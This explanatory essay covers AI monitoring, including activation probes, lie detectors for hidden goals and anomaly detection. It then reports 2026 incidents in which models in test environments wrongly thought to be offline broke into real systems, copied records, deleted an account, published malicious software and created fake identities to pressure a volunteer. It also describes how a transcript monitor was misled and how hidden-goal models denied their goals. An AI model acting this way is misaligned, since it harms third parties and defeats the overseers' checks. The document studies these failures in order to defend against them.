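The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long input because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and each ordinary token scores −1. With 100 ordinary tokens around it, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

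An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but in a long prompt the other tokens may still outweigh them. If ten tokens each have 1,000 times the normal weight, they supply about 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only about 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

One fix is to take the highest token score instead of an average. Ordinary text can't dilute that score, but a long prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million gets a very high score by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The real probes had this problem to varying degrees, and one version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

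When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the window probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would therefore stop about 77 harmless requests for each attack stopped.

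Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, which accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends uncertain cases to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

These results also show that a probe can score well in testing and still fail in use. A team that tested the linear probe only on short prompts would have measured a 14% miss rate and not known that the probe was almost useless on long ones. The remedy in this case was knowing how people would use the system, especially how long their inputs would be.

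### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

A probe for cyberattacks detects what a user wants, whereas the probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) are meant to detect an agent's own misconduct. They are trained to recognize "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This definition avoids the harder question of whether the model intends to deceive.

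The researchers still had to decide what counts as a belief. They accept three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example through a tool's output.
- The model gives one answer in a neutral setting and another under pressure.
- The model's training could have succeeded only if it learned the fact.

Their training set relies mainly on the first, because it lets anyone label a conversation without examining a particular model. The set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a falsehood. In many of them, a user asks an assistant whether its previous answer was accurate, and the assistant replies either truthfully or untruthfully.

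The researchers' software turns this lie detector into a monitor for agents by adding a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer and compares the probe's scores for the two. If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No" is a lie. The question defines what counts as a violation, and the facts about what the user wanted come from the agent's own record of the request.

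The tests used software agents with an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. The researchers measured each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

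The gap is wider when false alarms have to be rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. Even at that rate, an honest session of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Errors within a session probably cluster, which would lower the chance, but Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could be a problem in real use.

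The comparison also gives the probes an advantage, because activations can reflect the agent's reasoning and system prompt, neither of which the text monitors saw. The researchers had also explicitly told the agents to carry out the secret task, so the agents had a clear record of doing something the user hadn't requested. An agent that gradually drifts beyond its task may have no such record.

### The same denial, true or false

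Text can't settle every case, even in principle. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The false denials and the true ones could be word for word the same, so a monitor that read only the answers couldn't tell them apart.

The probes separated true from false denials with an AUROC of 90% to 99.7% for five of the eight models and 81% and 83% for two others. The probes can therefore extract some beliefs fairly well, at least from models built for the test. But a simpler method, comparing how likely the model itself was to admit or deny the lie, did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

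The probe reached only 63% on the eighth model, which was trained to do badly at maths on purpose. The researchers suggest that this model didn't believe it had the goal when they asked. As evidence, they report that the probe reached 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but such failures are hard to interpret. When a probe finds no lie, either the probe has failed or the model has no contrary belief at that moment, and no separate instrument measures beliefs directly.

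A belief can also depend on the setting. One model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2%, no better than chance, when it described a free user. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have had no warning that the hidden goal was active with business customers.

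### Labels from a model judge

Trained probes need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, but real agents produce too many long sessions for people to label by hand. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues described a probe trained entirely on labels from language models (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). They built it for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI.

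The labelling system divides each recorded session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation. A judge model then answers a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy for each chunk. If an answer is uncertain, the judge answers more specific questions or follows both branches, and it labels the chunk only if all possible outcomes agree. The system produced just over a million labelled chunks for training, about 234,000 of them harmful.

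The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running summary from one token to the next, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. It can raise an alarm mid-response. Running it on an extra GPU slowed Beam's output with 64 simultaneous users by only 0.6%.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions, many of which were difficult cases. Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

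In one example, a user described destroying a billing database as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged both the request and the agent's command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

The text classifiers did better in other settings. All three flagged under 0.1% of the harmless coding sessions, though they judged whole sessions while the probe judged every token. They were also better at recognizing single harmful requests when false alarms had to be rare. The probe's main strength was finding where in a long session the harm occurred. Training on a label for each chunk helped with this, but training on one label per session was better for deciding whether a session contained any harm.

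The 93.1% measures agreement with the judge. The same labelling system produced the training and test labels, so if it consistently misreads some kind of attack as harmless, the probe learns the error and the test counts it as correct. The test also leaves out the chunks that the judge couldn't decide on, which are probably among the hardest. Alfano and colleagues say the probe can beat a single-judgement classifier without being better than the longer procedure that labelled its training data. They list better labels as future work.

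A trained probe also applies a fixed norm, which a developer can change only with new labels and new training, whereas a text monitor's policy can be changed by rewriting its instructions. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that accept a description of the behaviour to detect. Until then, a probe like theirs suits a rule that applies to everyone, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks. It is much less suitable for authorization, because whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the user wants at the time. The question that Hollinsworth and colleagues append after each action avoids this limit, but only if the agent has understood the request.

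### Normal behaviour instead of hazard labels

Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of harm. Engineers record a model's activations during ordinary work and flag any later activations that differ too much from them. A common measure of the difference is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. With a single number instead of a list, $D$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations.

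Such a detector might catch a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to label. But it needs a record of normal behaviour that is broad enough to cover the agent's legitimate work and contains no undetected harm.

If the record is too narrow, the detector flags activity that is new but harmless. Suppose a single activation follows a bell curve in ordinary work and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations from the average. About 0.3% of normal readings then cause a false alarm. If the user starts a new kind of project that shifts the average by two standard deviations, the rate rises to 16%, although the agent is doing nothing wrong. Users would notice those alarms, and engineers could add the new work to the record.

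A contaminated record is more dangerous. If agents often deleted other people's files while engineers were collecting "normal" activations, the next such deletion will look normal. A harmful action can also produce ordinary activations, because deleting the wrong folder may require almost the same computation as deleting the right one.

The evidence for anomaly detectors is much less direct than for trained probes. The systems that Kramár, Alfano and their colleagues built for deployed models both rely on labelled examples of harm. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors and the model's own answers, but not with an anomaly detector. We therefore can't apply the error rates from these studies to anomaly detectors.

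### Sincere mistakes

Labels and access are not enough if the agent doesn't know that its action is wrong. Suppose a register wrongly lists a colleague's folder under the user's name, and the agent checks the register before deleting the folder. In its reasoning, the agent concludes that the folder belongs to the user. If the software then asks the agent whether it did anything the user didn't request, "No" is a sincere answer, and even a perfect lie detector won't flag it.

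Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, whether or not it is actually false. They write that probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief". In their tests, probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, possibly because small models represent fewer of the relevant facts clearly enough for a probe to read.

A reasoning monitor has a partial advantage because the agent may write down its mistaken belief. If the agent reasons that a database is only a test copy, a monitor that can look up the server's real status could catch the error before the agent deletes anything. But the monitor then needs its own correct information about the world, which reading the agent's reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary. Without that information, the agent's mistaken explanation of why the deletion is harmless looks the same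 as a correct one. The same problem would arise if the agent mistook a live system for a simulation.

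## Test environments wrongly believed to be offline

In 2026, several Claude models treated live systems as part of a security exercise while working in test environments that Anthropic believed were offline. The tests relied on isolation, which means running an agent where it can't reach anything that matters. An agent with no route to a company's database can't damage it, whatever the agent believes or intends, so the designers don't need to list hazards, predict what a command will do or ask what the user has permitted.

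A safety mechanism that relies on isolation works only if the boundary is where the people running the test think it is. If a connection is open by mistake, the mechanism offers no other protection, and the test may look the same from the inside as it would in a sealed environment.

### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models run without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the filters would hide what the models can do. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments discussed here. They had internet access, although the prompts described them as offline.

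Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that models had entered the systems of three real organizations in six runs, the earliest in April. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | What happened | What the model took the real system for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |
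| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a company's live application, copied user records and deleted an account | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one company's system and stopped after recognizing that the company was real | Part of a sealed copy of the internet |

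The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* gave a somewhat different account, saying that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on the procedures. On either account, nobody had confirmed that the environment matched its description in the prompt. OpenAI had a very similar incident with Irregular, in which its models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

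### One premise behind two defences

A sealed environment and a well-behaved model could fail together as defences because the designers and the model relied on the same false statement, that the environment was offline. The designers therefore had no reason to look for an open connection, and the model had a reason to think that its targets were fictional. Suppose one environment in 100 is open by mistake. If a correctly informed model would attack an outside system in one run out of 100, and the two failures were independent, both defences would fail in one run out of 10,000. If a misinformed model attacks in 80 runs out of 100, both fail in one run out of 125.

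None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, because the environment was supposed to be sealed, so that everything the model could reach was part of the exercise. With the connection open, that rule made any company the model could reach a target. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example because it had identified its target as a real company. When researchers paused the recorded run and questioned it, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system.

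Anthropic's researchers then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those that included a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model lacked a norm against acting on the site, which more facts about the company didn't supply.

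### Signs of reality inside a supposed simulation

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth were wrong about a fact, and they had plenty of evidence against it. By Bayes' rule, observations $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that are independent of one another change the odds that the internet is real as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{real})}{P(e_i \mid \text{simulated})}.$$

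Suppose a model gives its prompt so much weight that it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and each sign of reality is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three signs make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour. But if the model assumes that the simulation can imitate anything, every sign is as likely in the simulation as on the real internet, and no amount of evidence changes the odds.

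Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way. When security scanners installed its software, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic showed the outputs from the run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was debating whether the system was real.

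In replays from the moment Mythos 5 settled on its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it described the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

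In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and said that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faults the models for biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm. The replays support this view, but they start partway through runs that had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often a model would reach that point.

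The false premise also weakened a third defence, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without access to the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, however, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

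The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. If so, its decisions depended on the assumption that the exercise was contained.

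### Replications

To test more models, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way, which was correct here but wrong in the real incidents. A lower rate could therefore mean that a model has become more careful or that it responds differently to being tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake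 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Training may explain part of the bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. Mythos 5's final training also omitted some environments that teach models to accept failure, which Anthropic now calls a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of these environments showed less biased reasoning.

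### Finding the incidents afterwards

Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started its review on July 23, suspended its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched.

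That search covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, so it depended on another assumption about which runs were offline. It missed a batch that also had access. Staff found that batch, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that later agreed to investigate.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about incidents that resemble those four, but it is weak evidence of how many unfamiliar ones the scan would miss.

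Reviewing transcripts also can't prevent the harm it finds. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report.

### When the connection is deliberate

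AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in July in a test environment it knew was online. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

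AISI had made an untested assumption about how the agents would behave. It hadn't told them to avoid real people because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved.

AISI detected the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The actions began on July 25, and on the morning of July 28 a general security monitor raised an alarm about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alarm worked because it measured traffic and didn't depend on what anyone believed about the test.

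Live web access also caused problems in less hostile work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and running commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

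### Repairs and the facts they check

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and lists new measures for the company's own tests and for outside partners. Some measures check an assumption people had previously made, while others reduce the harm if it is false.

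| Repair | Assumed fact that it checks |
|---|---|
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | The environment has no internet access |
| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision | The sandbox has no flaw that the model can exploit |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | The model has a permitted way to succeed |
| Monitor each run and stop it if the model reaches the internet | The boundary still holds during the run |
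| State limits as instructions, not as descriptions of the environment | None, but the limits apply even if the connection is open |
| Move high-risk tests to stronger isolation | None, but escape becomes harder |

Telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" is an easy and useful change, because the instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the machine, while the original wording becomes false and misleads the model. But a single instruction may become less effective over a long run. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions.

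Checking in advance that a task can be solved would also have missed two of the four incidents, because the target disappeared during the run. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own. Opus 4.6 then tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. In every replay where researchers offered the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing its target. A way to quit is a safe fallback if it works, so it needs to be tested too.

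### Making an open boundary noticeable

The most direct way to test whether an environment is offline is to run a small program inside it, before the agent's run, that tries to contact a server the evaluators control. If the message arrives, the environment is not offline. The program has to run on every machine the agent might enter. The internal research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a test from its starting machine alone could have missed the connection.

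If no message arrives, the environment may be offline or the test may be broken. Engineers can tell which by first running the test with a connection open, to confirm that it reports one. The system should then start the evaluation only if the test has worked and found no connection, and refuse if the result is missing or unclear. Refusing by mistake delays the evaluation, but an engineer will notice immediately, whereas a connection missed at the start may go unnoticed for months.

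A test at the start can't detect a change made ten hours later, so the boundary also needs an alarm on outbound traffic. In an environment meant to be offline, the only legitimate outside connection is to the model, so any other connection can trigger the alarm. The alarm should monitor traffic from a point outside the environment and not take its settings from the configuration it is checking. Otherwise, one error could disable both the boundary and the alarm.

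Evaluators whose tests need the live internet can't use such a simple rule. AISI plans finer network controls for these tests, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Its staff will have to decide which outside connections each test needs. Even a website they permit can still have real people on it.
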